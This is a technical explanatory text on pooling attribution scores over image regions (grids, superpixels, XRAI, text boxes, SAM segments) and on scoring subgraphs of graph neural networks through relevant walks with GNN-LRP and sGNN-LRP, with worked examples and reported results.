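A grid cuts the image into equal rectangles. It does not depend on the image's content, and its only setting is the cell size. Every image gets the same cells, so one can compare the same cell across a data set.

A grid's weakness is that its borders don't follow the objects in the image. Suppose the rooster's comb has a total relevance of 10, spread evenly, and a patch of sky has 3. If the comb lies inside one cell, that cell scores 10 and ranks first. If the comb is centered on a corner where four cells meet, each gets 2.5, and the sky outranks all four. A cell can also mix object and background. If it holds half the beak, with a relevance of 4, and a piece of fence with −3, it scores 1, which doesn't reflect the relevance of either. Smaller cells reduce this mixing but split more features.

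For some purposes, how the image is divided hardly matters. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) looked for classifiers that rely on a person's sex when they should be judging hair colour or disease. They ranked image regions by mean attribution, both for the classifier and for a network trained to predict sex, and measured how well the two rankings agreed beyond what a network trained on balanced data would explain. On photographs of faces, the correlation for one architecture was 0.96 with cells of 8 by 8 pixels, cells of 16 by 16 pixels or 256 superpixels, and 0.97 with 64 superpixels. On chest X-rays, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.92.

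The setting favoured grids, though. Faces and X-rays are roughly aligned, so a grid cell covers about the same body part in each image. The superpixels were also the same for every image, because they came from one averaged edge map. The heatmaps were coarse as well. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer, which has only 7 by 7 positions in this architecture, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. All four partitions were therefore finer than the original 7 by 7 map.

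For brain scans, Achara and colleagues used an anatomical atlas with 95 regions. An atlas gives every region a name that doctors know, but one must already exist for the subject, and each scan must first be aligned with it.

Region borders matter more in ordinary photographs, which are not aligned. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares a 7-by-7 grid with 49 superpixels on 1,000 photographs and three networks, combining each division with several formulas for scoring a region, including LIME's. To measure quality, it removes pixels from the image in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and takes the difference between the areas under the two output curves, where a larger difference is better.

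With LIME's formula, the grid scored 15.0% and the superpixels 17.4%. With SHAP, a variant that weights the copies differently, the scores were 14.6% and 17.5%. The four formulas that Pihlgren and Främling tested on the grid with the full range of samples scored between 14.6% and 15.8%, so changing the borders made more difference than changing the formula. Softening the grid's borders, by giving each pixel a blend of the scores of nearby regions, raised its score with LIME's formula to 16.8%, three quarters of the way to the hard-edged superpixels. Much of the grid's disadvantage may therefore come from its abrupt edges.

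### Superpixels

Superpixel algorithms assume that neighbouring pixels of similar colour belong to the same thing. They differ mainly in how they weigh colour against distance and in how much control they give over region size. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes the common algorithms.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) places $k$ centres on a regular grid. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre in its neighbourhood, moves every centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats. For an image of $N$ pixels the spacing of the centres is $S=\sqrt{N/k}$, and the distance between a pixel and a centre is

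$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the image and $m$ a setting called compactness. Take the 224-by-224 rooster image with 49 centres, so that $S=32$. A pixel at the edge of the comb differs by 5 in colour from a centre on the comb, 24 pixels away, and by 20 from a centre in the sky, 8 pixels away. With $m=10$ the distances are 9.0 and 20.2, and the pixel joins the comb. With $m=40$ they are 30.4 and 22.4, and it joins the sky. High compactness gives tidy regions that behave more and more like a grid, while low compactness gives ragged ones that follow the colours.

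Quickshift, LIME's default, forms regions by linking pixels rather than grouping them around centres. It estimates how densely pixels are packed around each pixel in a space that combines colour and position, then links that pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. The links form trees, and each tree becomes a region. The user sets the neighbourhood width for the density estimate and the maximum link length, which affect the number of regions only indirectly.

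Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and merges neighbours when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. A scale setting controls how readily it merges regions. The regions vary greatly in size, since a plain sky can become one region while a patterned shirt breaks into dozens. Ranking regions by summed relevance therefore favours large ones such as the sky.

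An algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Schallner and colleagues trained a network to detect malaria parasites in pictures of blood cells, and compared LIME's top region with the area people had marked as the parasite. They measured overlap as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. On 85 correctly classified infected cells, Quickshift had an average overlap of 0.52 with its usual settings and 0.89 with settings tuned to the task. Among the other tuned algorithms, Felzenszwalb reached 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed, which floods the image from evenly spaced markers as if its edges were hills, 0.98. Tuning Quickshift made a larger difference than switching between any of the tuned algorithms.

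These figures favour the even-sized methods because a parasite is a small, compact blob. Schallner and colleagues expect Felzenszwalb's method to do better on large, uneven features. They also tuned every algorithm to maximise overlap with the marked areas, which is impossible for unmarked photographs.

Superpixels go wrong when colour boundaries don't match object boundaries. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists partly covered objects, noisy images and patterns such as zebra stripes as examples. Grouping by colour splits a zebra into black and white bands, and may merge the white ones with a pale background. *LIMEcraft* lets the user draw the regions by hand instead. This works well for a doctor examining one skin lesion but is impractical for 10,000 images, and the user may not think to outline the feature the network relies on.

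### XRAI: growing an explanation from many segmentations

If no single setting is right, one can use several at once. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) do this in *XRAI*, which builds on integrated gradients.

XRAI first over-segments the image, running Felzenszwalb's algorithm at six scales from 50 to 1,200 and discarding segments of fewer than 20 pixels. Each scale covers the image roughly once, so the candidates together cover it about six times, and a bird's eye, head and whole body may all be separate segments. XRAI then widens every segment by 5 pixels, because attribution tends to collect on both sides of an edge and a border running exactly along the edge would split it.

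Next it computes integrated gradients twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one. In one of the paper's pictures, a black baseline alone gave almost no attribution to a black beetle and a lot to the bright background. Using both baselines gives dark and bright pixels the same chance of receiving attribution, because a pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 has distances from black and white that always add up to 1 ($|x-0|+|x-1|=1$).

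The last step selects the regions. XRAI starts with an empty mask $M$ and computes a gain for every candidate segment $s$,

$$g_s=\frac{\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i}{|s\setminus M|},$$

where $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $s\setminus M$ is the part of the segment that the mask doesn't cover yet. It adds the segment with the highest gain to the mask, recomputes the gains, and continues until the mask covers the image or the segments run out. (Kapishnikov and colleagues give a second version of the gain, based on the whole mask after the addition, and used it for their published results.)

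Suppose the candidates are a comb of 100 pixels with a total attribution of 10, a head of 400 pixels that includes the comb and has a total of 16, and a body of 3,000 pixels with a total of 15. Their gains are 0.1, 0.04 and 0.005, so the comb goes in first. The rest of the head goes in next, since its 300 pixels have a total attribution of 6, a gain of 0.02. Although the candidates overlap, each step adds only new pixels, so the additions partition the area the mask covers. One could report their sums as pooled scores, but XRAI reports only the order. Because the gain is a mean, that order favours small, dense regions.

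Kapishnikov and colleagues justify pooling itself with a small experiment. They built functions of two pixels with a sharp peak, so that changing either pixel would destroy the prediction. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, depending on how the function behaved far from the peak, but the two scores always added up to 1. This is only limited support for region sums, because the two pixels were the whole image, and conservation doesn't guarantee the sum over part of an image. Their other example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, is more relevant. The attributions for "cat" were a mixture of positive and negative scores on both animals, but they summed to a positive number over the cat and a negative one over the dog.

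To test XRAI, the team blurred each image completely, sharpened its regions in order of rank, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy recovered. They plotted accuracy against the image's compressed file size because plotting against the sharpened area would have penalised methods that highlight connected regions. On a ResNet50 network, the area under the curve was 0.728 for XRAI, 0.727 for Grad-CAM and 0.579 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines. When they measured the network's confidence instead of its accuracy, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI, at 0.760 to 0.749. On an Inception network, XRAI led on both measures. XRAI also matched the outlines of objects better than Grad-CAM, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and wrongly included pixels) of 0.786 to 0.715.

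These results are from 2019, and the comparison included neither LRP nor anything newer. XRAI did less well in later tests. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) used heatmaps to draw boxes around birds and measured how often the box matched the true one, averaged over three levels of strictness. On a ResNet18 network, XRAI scored 31.3%, plain integrated gradients 36.7% and LRP 63.6%. On VGG-16, XRAI did better than integrated gradients but still worse than LRP. The idea of taking candidate regions at many scales and using attributions to choose among them has lasted.

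### Documents, where similar colour is the wrong criterion

XRAI can correct a poor choice of scale, but all of its candidate regions come from colour, which is nearly useless on a scanned page. Ink is dark and paper is light everywhere, so a letter differs more from the paper inside its own loop than from a letter in an unrelated paragraph. An algorithm that groups similar neighbours breaks words into strokes and gaps, or joins a short line of text to the blank space around it. The meaningful units, such as a column, an address or a table, contain both ink and paper, and alignment and white space define them.

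Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured what this does to LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. They compared two superpixel algorithms with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Some divisions kept these boxes whole and cut the rest of the page into a grid.

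The table gives most of their averages. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the network's output across the blanked-out copies that LIME's linear model reproduces. Insertion and deletion are areas under the curves described earlier, so higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better.

| Regions | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
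| Text boxes only | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 4×4 grid | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 10×10 grid | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30×10 grid | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores by a wide margin. The linear models built on superpixels fitted the network poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.389 for Quickshift and 0.218 for SLIC, so they missed most of the variation in its output. Even the linear model built on text boxes left 44% of the variation unexplained.

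Quickshift's good deletion score of 0.073 is weak evidence that the top-ranked regions were the important ones. Its insertion score is nearly the same, so the output apparently dropped fast because it was low for most partly blanked pages, whichever regions were missing.

Whether regions follow the text explains only part of these differences. The 4×4 grid ignores the text and still beat SLIC on $R^2$ and insertion, while text boxes combined with a fine grid fitted worse than Quickshift. The number of regions also matters, because a linear model with hundreds of weights needs more copies of the page before its weights settle. The text boxes also leave out the background, so they don't partition the page. When Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as one more region, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359. They blanked out regions in black, and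 turning the whole white background black probably disturbs the network more than removing any piece of text. Pooling relevance scores avoids this problem because it blanks nothing out.

The most practical result concerns the identification codes printed on many documents in this collection. These codes reveal a document's category, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers lost accuracy when researchers covered them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. LIME with SLIC ranked it among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71. The code is small, so SLIC merges it with blank paper or divides it among several regions. The comparison somewhat favors the text boxes, since the team started from documents where they had ranked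 the code first and did not count the opposite cases. But someone checking this classifier with superpixels could easily have missed that it relied on the codes.

### Regions from the network's own activations

Text boxes work as regions for documents because we already know that documents consist of text. When we don't know the right units in advance, we can derive candidates from the network. Boubekki and colleagues group pixels that the network processes similarly, regardless of colour, and call the resulting regions neuro-activated superpixels.

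At each position in the image, every layer of a convolutional network produces a list of activations, one per channel. The method enlarges the maps from several layers to a common size. It scales each list to the same norm and divides it by the number of channels plus one, so that deep layers with many channels do not dominate. It then joins the lists from the different layers at each position and sorts the positions into $K$ clusters with k-means, the same kind of clustering that SLIC uses. Two distant patches can fall in the same cluster. In a picture of a monkey, for example, the white tail formed its own region but shared a cluster with the white fur on the back.

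The user chooses $K$ and the layers. Early layers give borders that follow edges and brightness, much like ordinary superpixels, and late layers give fewer, more abstract regions. In a picture of a person beside a car, the late layers put the person and the wheels in one region with $K=5$, but gave the person a separate region with $K=10$. The network had learned ten categories, none of them for people, and Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the person matters little to it. That reading is plausible, but the clustering doesn't use the network's output, so it only shows which parts the network represents similarly. Relevance scores are needed to find which parts it uses for the prediction.

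In the bird experiment, the team replaced each pixel's score with the mean of its region and counted how often the resulting box overlapped the true box by at least 70%, measuring overlap as in the malaria study. On ResNet18, the activation-based regions raised this rate from 24.0% to 33.0% for LRP, whereas SLIC lowered it to 12.5%. For Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, the activation-based regions raised it from 9.9% to 31.0%. At the lenient threshold of 30% overlap, they lowered LRP's result from 95.4% to 91.6%. The paper describes the improvement at 70% as consistent across methods and architectures, but in its appendix the figure for LRP on VGG-16 fell from 44.9% to 36.7%. That combination was already the most precise in the test, and averaging over regions may have removed detail.

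The method has practical drawbacks too. K-means starts from random positions, so the borders shift from run to run. Hierarchical clustering produces the same regions every time but takes much longer. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, produced regions with many artefacts. The regions also depend on the network, so two networks divide the same photograph differently, which makes their pooled scores hard to compare.

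### Segments from a foundation model

The newest option is to use a second network that has learned to outline objects. This is usually SAM (Segment Anything), a large model that can outline nearly anything visible in a photograph without knowing the categories in advance. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) presents DSEG-LIME, which uses SAM's segments as the regions for LIME. The same segments would also work for pooling.

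SAM's output is not a partition, so most of the work lies in making one. DSEG-LIME prompts SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and gets a set of overlapping masks, for example one for an airliner, one for its wing and one for an engine. It drops masks smaller than 500 pixels. Then it arranges the rest in a tree by measuring how much of one mask lies inside another,

$$\text{overlap}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{|s_1\cap s_2|}{|s_2|}.$$

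If the airliner has 20,000 pixels and the wing has 4,000, of which 3,900 lie inside the airliner, the overlap is 0.975 of the wing but only 0.195 of the airliner, so the wing becomes a part of the airliner. The masks that are not part of any other mask are at the top of the tree and become the regions. Any leftover pixels join the nearest region.

If the user asks for more detail, the method replaces the highest-scoring regions with their parts and runs LIME again. For a photograph of an airliner, the first round highlighted the whole aircraft and the second highlighted its body. For a cross between a horse and a zebra, which the network had labelled a zebra, the first round highlighted the entire animal and the second highlighted the striped patches. The first explanation was correct, but it couldn't show why the network chose "zebra" over "horse". SAM can't find any parts in a banana, so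 both rounds gave the same explanation.

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 images, adjusting four superpixel algorithms so that each produced a similar number of regions. When they removed the highlighted regions, the network changed its prediction for 72 images with DSEG-LIME and for between 33 and 44 with the superpixels. Part of the difference comes from size, because the highlighted SAM segments covered 17% of the image on average and the superpixels 12% to 15%. Removing a whole dog will change the prediction "dog" more reliably than removing its ear. With the finer second round, the count fell to 45, close to SLIC's 39. The advantage seems to lie mostly in capturing an object in one piece. (People also preferred these explanations, a result that belongs with the question of how much detail to show.)

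This approach assumes that the objects people recognise are the right units, and it can fail in two ways. First, SAM may not find the object. For a hermit crab on sand, it returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare, while SLIC still produced usable regions. Second, SAM may find an object that the network doesn't treat as a unit. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes such a case with organs in 3D scans. In maps explaining false detections, different parts of a single organ had scores with opposite signs. A single score for the whole organ would have cancelled them out and hidden where the error came from.

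Some researchers consider meaningful segments clearly better. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which scores regions arranged in a tree, compares a grid, SLIC and its own segmentation by meaning. It finds that the grid fits object outlines poorly and that SLIC both joins unrelated pixels and breaks up coherent features. But the comparison is made by looking at heatmaps, and a heatmap that neatly fills an object looks convincing whether or not the network used all of it. Networks often rely on things that nobody would have chosen as a region, such as the headset in the depression videos and the codes on the scanned documents.

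### Coarser heatmaps without regions

One can also make a heatmap coarser without drawing any borders. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) does this by applying LRP as usual only down to a chosen layer. Below that layer, the flat rule spreads each neuron's relevance evenly, layer by layer, down to the neuron's receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect it.

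The cut-off layer is the only setting, and it has a large effect. In VGG-16, the receptive field is 6 pixels wide after the first pooling layer (which shrinks the feature map and is unrelated to relevance pooling), 44 after the third and 212 after the fifth. The image is 224 pixels wide, so a cut-off near the output blurs nearly everything together. The method also works only with layers that keep their spatial layout. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes the whole input, so spreading relevance evenly would give a uniform heatmap.

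Stopping LRP early can give different region scores from running it to the pixels and pooling afterwards. Suppose that, in a row of four pixels, neuron A has a relevance of 6 and takes input from pixels 1 to 3, and neuron B has a relevance of 2 and takes input from pixels 2 to 4. Suppose also that A responded only to pixel 1 and B only to pixel 4. Full LRP gives the pixels 6, 0, 0 and 2, so the left half gets 6 and the right half gets 2. If LRP stops at the two neurons, each neuron's relevance is split evenly over its three pixels. A gives 2 to each and B gives about 0.67 to each, so the pixels get 2, 2.67, 2.67 and 0.67. The left half now gets 4.67 and the right half 3.33. Both methods give a total of 8, but stopping early moves relevance across the middle because the even split ignores which pixels the neurons responded to.

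Pooling afterwards therefore keeps the lower layers' information about location, up to the borders of the regions, and gives each region a definite total. Stopping early loses that information but avoids the risk of misplaced borders. It suits a reader who wants to see roughly which parts of an image a network relies on, but it can't be used to measure how much relevance the comb received.

Bach and colleagues also used the idea in reverse, to sharpen the Fisher vector's heatmaps. Earlier explanations of this classifier assigned relevance only as far down as its local descriptors, each of which summarises a small patch of the image. Each descriptor divides its patch into 4 by 4 bins, so assigning relevance to the bins gave 16 times the resolution. In a photograph of a dog in the snow, the finer map showed the Fisher vector responding to the dog's eyes and to black pebbles that resembled eyes,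 while the neural network responded to a nose below a pair of eyes. For a chair, the fine map showed that the Fisher vector used mostly the chair's structure, which had been hard to see in the coarse map. The comparison covers only a handful of pictures, but it suggests using the coarse map to find the area that matters and the fine map to see what the classifier responds to there.

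## Scoring a subgraph from the walks inside it

The score of an image region is the sum of its pixel scores. Summing node scores over a subgraph would lose much of what a graph neural network (GNN) does with the connections between nodes, so GNN-LRP, an extension of LRP, scores walks instead. A walk is a route that information takes from node to node through the network's layers. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and defined a subgraph's score as the sum of the scores of all walks that stay inside it. Walks that cross the border count towards neither side, so subgraph scores don't add up the way region scores do.

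### Why node scores are too coarse

A GNN uses the table of connections in every layer but receives its nodes' features only at the first. An ordinary node score therefore reflects only the node's input features. As Schnake and colleagues point out, the score doesn't show whether the node mattered by itself or because of its neighbours.

Take a path of three nodes, A–B–C, in which B has an edge to A and another to C. Each node also has an edge to itself, so that it can keep its own information. Suppose that the network has two layers, one number $h$ per node and no rectifiers, and that it adds up the nodes at the end. With $\lambda_{JK}$ for the weight of the edge from J to K, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the learned weights of the two layers, the output is

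$$f=\sum_{J}\sum_{K}\sum_{L}h_J\,\lambda_{JK}\,w_1\,\lambda_{KL}\,w_2.$$

Each term belongs to one walk, which starts at J in the input, passes through K in the middle and ends at L in the last layer. On the walk ABB, for example, information moves from A to B in the first layer and stays at B in the second.

Each term is a product, so the edges of a walk jointly determine its contribution. If the walk ABB contributes 0.4, removing either of its two edges removes the full 0.4, so scoring each edge by the drop in output would count the same 0.4 twice. The walk BAB uses the edge between A and B in both layers, so if it contributes 0.3, halving that edge's weight reduces the contribution to a quarter of its value, 0.075.

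*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about edges. In a GNN without nonlinear steps, removing edges from a single layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores in that layer. Removing an edge from the graph is different, because the edge disappears from every layer at once and the effects multiply.

### Working back from the output to a walk

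Rectifiers complicate the formula but preserve its structure. In a GNN with $T$ layers, rectifiers and no biases, doubling every edge weight multiplies the output by $2^T$, or by four when there are two layers. Schnake and colleagues use this to show that the output divides completely among groups of $T$ edges. They expand it as a Taylor series around a copy of the graph whose edge weights are close to zero, and all the terms with more or fewer than $T$ edges vanish.

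A group of edges doesn't record the order of the steps. The walks ABA and BAB both use the step from A to B and the step from B to A, but in different layers. Walks keep the order, so they also show whether two nodes exchanged information early or late in the network. Adding up the scores of the walks that use the same edges still gives the group's score.

Computing the terms directly would require derivatives of order $T$, which is impractical for a large network. GNN-LRP reaches the same kind of decomposition through a chain of ordinary attributions:

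1. Divide the output among the nodes of the last layer. This gives a score $R_L$ for each node L.
2. Divide each $R_L$ among the nodes of the layer below that sent information to L. This gives a score $R_{KL}$ for each pair.
3. Divide each $R_{KL}$ in the same way to get $R_{JKL}$, and continue until the walk reaches the input.

The path A–B–C has 17 possible walks through two layers. Suppose seven of them have the scores below, the other ten score zero, and the output is 0.8.

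| Walk | Score | Starts at | Stays inside {A, B} or {C}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.2 | A | {A, B} |
| BBB | 0.1 | B | {A, B} |
| ABB | 0.4 | A | {A, B} |
| BAB | 0.3 | B | {A, B} |
| BCB | −0.5 | B | Crosses |
| CCC | 0.1 | C | {C} |
| CBB | 0.2 | C | Crosses |

The first step gives A 0.2, B 0.5 and C 0.1 in the last layer. The second step splits B's 0.5 across the middle layer, giving 0.3 to A, 0.7 to B and −0.5 to C. The third step splits B's 0.7 into 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, which are the scores of the walks ABB, BBB and CBB. A's 0.3 and C's −0.5 both go back to B, so BAB scores 0.3 and BCB scores −0.5.

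Any method that divides a quantity among inputs could do the splitting. Schnake and colleagues first tried gradient times input, in a version they call GNN-GI. It loses part of the output when the neurons have biases, and its gradients are noisy in deep networks, so they replaced it with LRP at every step.

### The rule for a graph convolutional network

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is one of the simplest GNNs. In each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' activations, weighted by the edges, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a rectifier. Real networks have many neurons per node, so small letters here stand for neurons and capitals for nodes. The relevance that neuron $j$ of node J receives along a walk through K and L is

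$$R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots},\qquad w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w).$$

The fraction is the same as in ordinary LRP, a neuron's contribution divided by the total that the upper neuron received, but the sum in front of it is different. Ordinary LRP adds up the shares from all upper neurons, whichever node they belong to, while GNN-LRP adds up only the shares from the neurons of node K. This keeps walks through K separate from walks through other nodes. At the input, adding up the relevance of the starting node's neurons gives the walk's score.

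The setting $\gamma$ strengthens positive weights. Suppose that node B has a single neuron in the last layer with a relevance of 0.5, and that it received contributions of 3 from A, 7 from B and −5 from C. With $\gamma=0$, the shares are 0.3, 0.7 and −0.5, as in the example. With $\gamma=1$, if all the weights behind the positive contributions are positive, those contributions double to 6 and 14, the total becomes 15, and the shares become 0.2, 0.47 and −0.17. The shares still sum to 0.5, but the negative share for the route through C is two thirds smaller. Because a subgraph's score depends on $\gamma$, any report of the score should include it. A common choice is to lower $\gamma$ from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last.

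The rule can be applied layer after layer only if the relevance arriving at a neuron is its activation times a factor that hardly changes with the activations below. Schnake and colleagues show that if this holds in one layer, their rule makes it hold approximately in the next. A similar rule, which adds up the neurons in a node and then strengthens the positive totals, doesn't preserve this property, so the same argument can't justify using it for more than one step.

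Other architectures need their own versions of the rule. In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), each node passes its neighbours' summed activations through a small neural network. Relevance goes back through this network by ordinary LRP and then splits among the neighbours. Schnake and colleagues give a third rule for spectral networks, and they also apply the method to SchNet, a GNN for molecules, and to VGG-16. Biases also absorb some relevance here, so the total relevance over all walks only approximately equals the output. To keep this unexplained part small in their tests on artificial graphs, the researchers trained networks whose biases could not be positive.

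### Adding up the walks inside a subgraph

For a set of nodes $S$, the subgraph relevance is

$$R^{S}=\sum_{W\subseteq S}R_W,$$

where $W\subseteq S$ means that every node on the walk belongs to $S$. In the example, four walks stay inside {A, B}, and the score of this subgraph is $0.2+0.1+0.4+0.3=1.0$.

Pooling by starting node gives a different answer. The walks from A, B and C add up to node scores of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, which sum to the output of 0.8. Adding the scores of A and B gives 0.5 instead of 1.0. The difference comes from BCB, which starts and ends at B but passes through C. Pooling by starting node assigns its −0.5 to B, although the effect depends just as much on C. B takes part in most of the positive evidence, and the negative evidence comes from its interaction with C, but someone reading only the node scores would conclude that B counts slightly against the prediction.

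Schnake and colleagues compared walk scores with node scores on random graphs of 20 nodes. They trained a two-layer GIN to distinguish graphs in which new nodes attach mostly to well-connected ones from graphs with more evenly spread connections. Its accuracy was over 95%. For a graph of the first kind, walks that stayed at or passed through the best-connected node supplied most of the positive relevance, while walks among the outlying nodes had scores near or slightly below zero. Node scores also highlighted relevant nodes, but didn't show whether a node mattered alone or together with its neighbours. Pooling the walk scores by first node reproduced the node scores exactly, so the walk scores contained all the information in the node scores and more.

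A subgraph score measures how much of the network's prediction for the complete graph passed along walks inside the subgraph. This can differ from the output the network would give for the subgraph alone, because the activations in the rule come from the complete graph and the denominator includes contributions from nodes outside $S$. If one cut C off and ran the network again, the activations at B would change and some rectifiers might switch on or off. The score of 1.0 for {A, B} predicts the output for the isolated pair only as far as those activations stay the same.

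### Walks that cross the border

The subgraphs {A, B} and {C} form a partition. Their scores, 1.0 and 0.1, sum to 1.1, but the output is 0.8. The walks BCB and CBB account for the difference of −0.3 because they use nodes from both subgraphs, so neither score includes them.

With pixel scores this can't happen, because each pixel belongs to exactly one region. A partition of the nodes is not a partition of the walks. The size of the gap depends on where the borders run:

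| Groups | Scores inside | Sum | Crossing walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C} | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| {A}, {B, C} | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Moving B from one group to the other changes the crossing relevance from −0.3 to 0.7, nearly the whole output. The subgraph scores over a partition therefore add up to the output only if the crossing relevance is included. Finding it requires no extra computation, since it equals the output minus the scores inside the groups. A large crossing relevance is a sign that the borders split something the network treats as a unit.

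With more than two groups, a reader may want to know which of them interact. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, work this out by inclusion and exclusion. The interaction of two groups is the score of their union minus the score of each. For A and B this is $1.0-0.2-0.1=0.7$, the sum of ABB and BAB. For B and C it is $-0.1-0.1-0.1=-0.3$, and for A and C it is zero because no walk with a nonzero score joins them. For three groups, one also has to add back what the pairs subtract twice:

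$$R^{ABC}_{\leftrightarrow}=R^{ABC}-R^{AB}-R^{AC}-R^{BC}+R^{A}+R^{B}+R^{C}.$$

Here the result is $0.8-1.0-0.3+0.1+0.4=0$, because no relevant walk visits all three nodes. The single-node scores and the interactions again add up to the whole score, $0.4+0.7-0.3=0.8$.

The number of possible interactions doubles with each additional group, so for ten groups one would normally compute the 45 pairwise interactions and put the rest into a remainder. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) goes further and scores logical statements about features, such as "this group and not that one". The method needs only "and" and "not", because every other logical connective can be built from them. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* notes that when the method explains a GNN with LRP, it builds all its other scores from subgraph relevance.

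### Summing inside the backward pass

Listing every walk in a subgraph soon becomes impractical as the network gets deeper. A subgraph of five nodes has $5^4=625$ sequences of nodes through three layers and $5^8=390{,}625$ through seven. GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for each walk, so the computation time for a subgraph score grows exponentially with depth.

Xiong and colleagues removed this obstacle with a method called sGNN-LRP, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. (The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so it can look newer than it is.) Their idea rests on the distributive law, $ab+ac=a(b+c)$. A walk's score is a product of shares, and each share depends only on two neighbouring layers. Instead of following every walk to the end and adding up the results, one can add up the relevance at each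 layer and pass on the total:

$$R_{j}=\sum_{K\in S}\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_k.$$

The rule differs from the one for a single walk only in its extra sum over the nodes K in $S$. In each layer, the method drops the relevance that has reached a node outside $S$ and propagates the rest.

For {A, B}, the pass starts with 0.2 at A and 0.5 at B and drops the 0.1 at C. In the middle layer, A receives 0.2 from itself and 0.3 from B, which makes 0.5. B receives 0.7, and the −0.5 at C drops out. In the last step, A's 0.5 stays inside the subgraph. Of B's 0.7, 0.2 goes to C and drops out, which leaves 0.5. The score is $0.5+0.5=1.0$, the same as before, without a list of walks. (Each node carries one number per neuron, not just its total, so the merging doesn't blur the shares.)

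Xiong and colleagues compare calculating the relevance of a subgraph $S$ to following a particle that moves through the network from the output to the input. The probability that the particle never leaves $S$ is a sum over many paths, which one can calculate step by step if the particle's next position depends only on its present one. Subgraph relevance has the same form, except that its shares can be negative. The comparison was useful because statisticians had long had efficient algorithms for this kind of process.

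The number of operations is now of order $L|S|^2$ for $L$ layers and $|S|$ nodes, instead of $|S|^L$. The table shows the average times for a five-node subgraph on an ordinary processor. BA-2motif consists of 1,000 artificial graphs, each a 20-node random graph with a five-node motif attached.

| Data | Layers | Listing walks (ms) | sGNN-LRP (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif | 3 | 224 | 4.2 |
| BA-2motif | 5 | 6,070 | 6.4 |
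| BA-2motif | 7 | 142,000 | 9.8 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 3 | 4,230 | 28.9 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 3 | 4,280 | 26.7 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 3 | 316,000 | 29.9 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (online discussions) | 5 | Failed | 195 |

The times on BA-2motif follow the formulas closely. From three to seven layers, the number of node sequences grows by a factor of 625, and the time to list walks grows by a factor of about 630. $L|S|^2$ grows from 75 to 175, a factor of 2.3, and the time for sGNN-LRP grows by the same factor. On the Reddit graphs, which have about 430 nodes on average, listing walks ran out of memory or exceeded the six-minute limit. A pass of sGNN-LRP takes about as much computation as a prediction, and in the team's comparison it was much faster than GNNExplainer, a popular method that searches for the most important edges by repeated optimisation.

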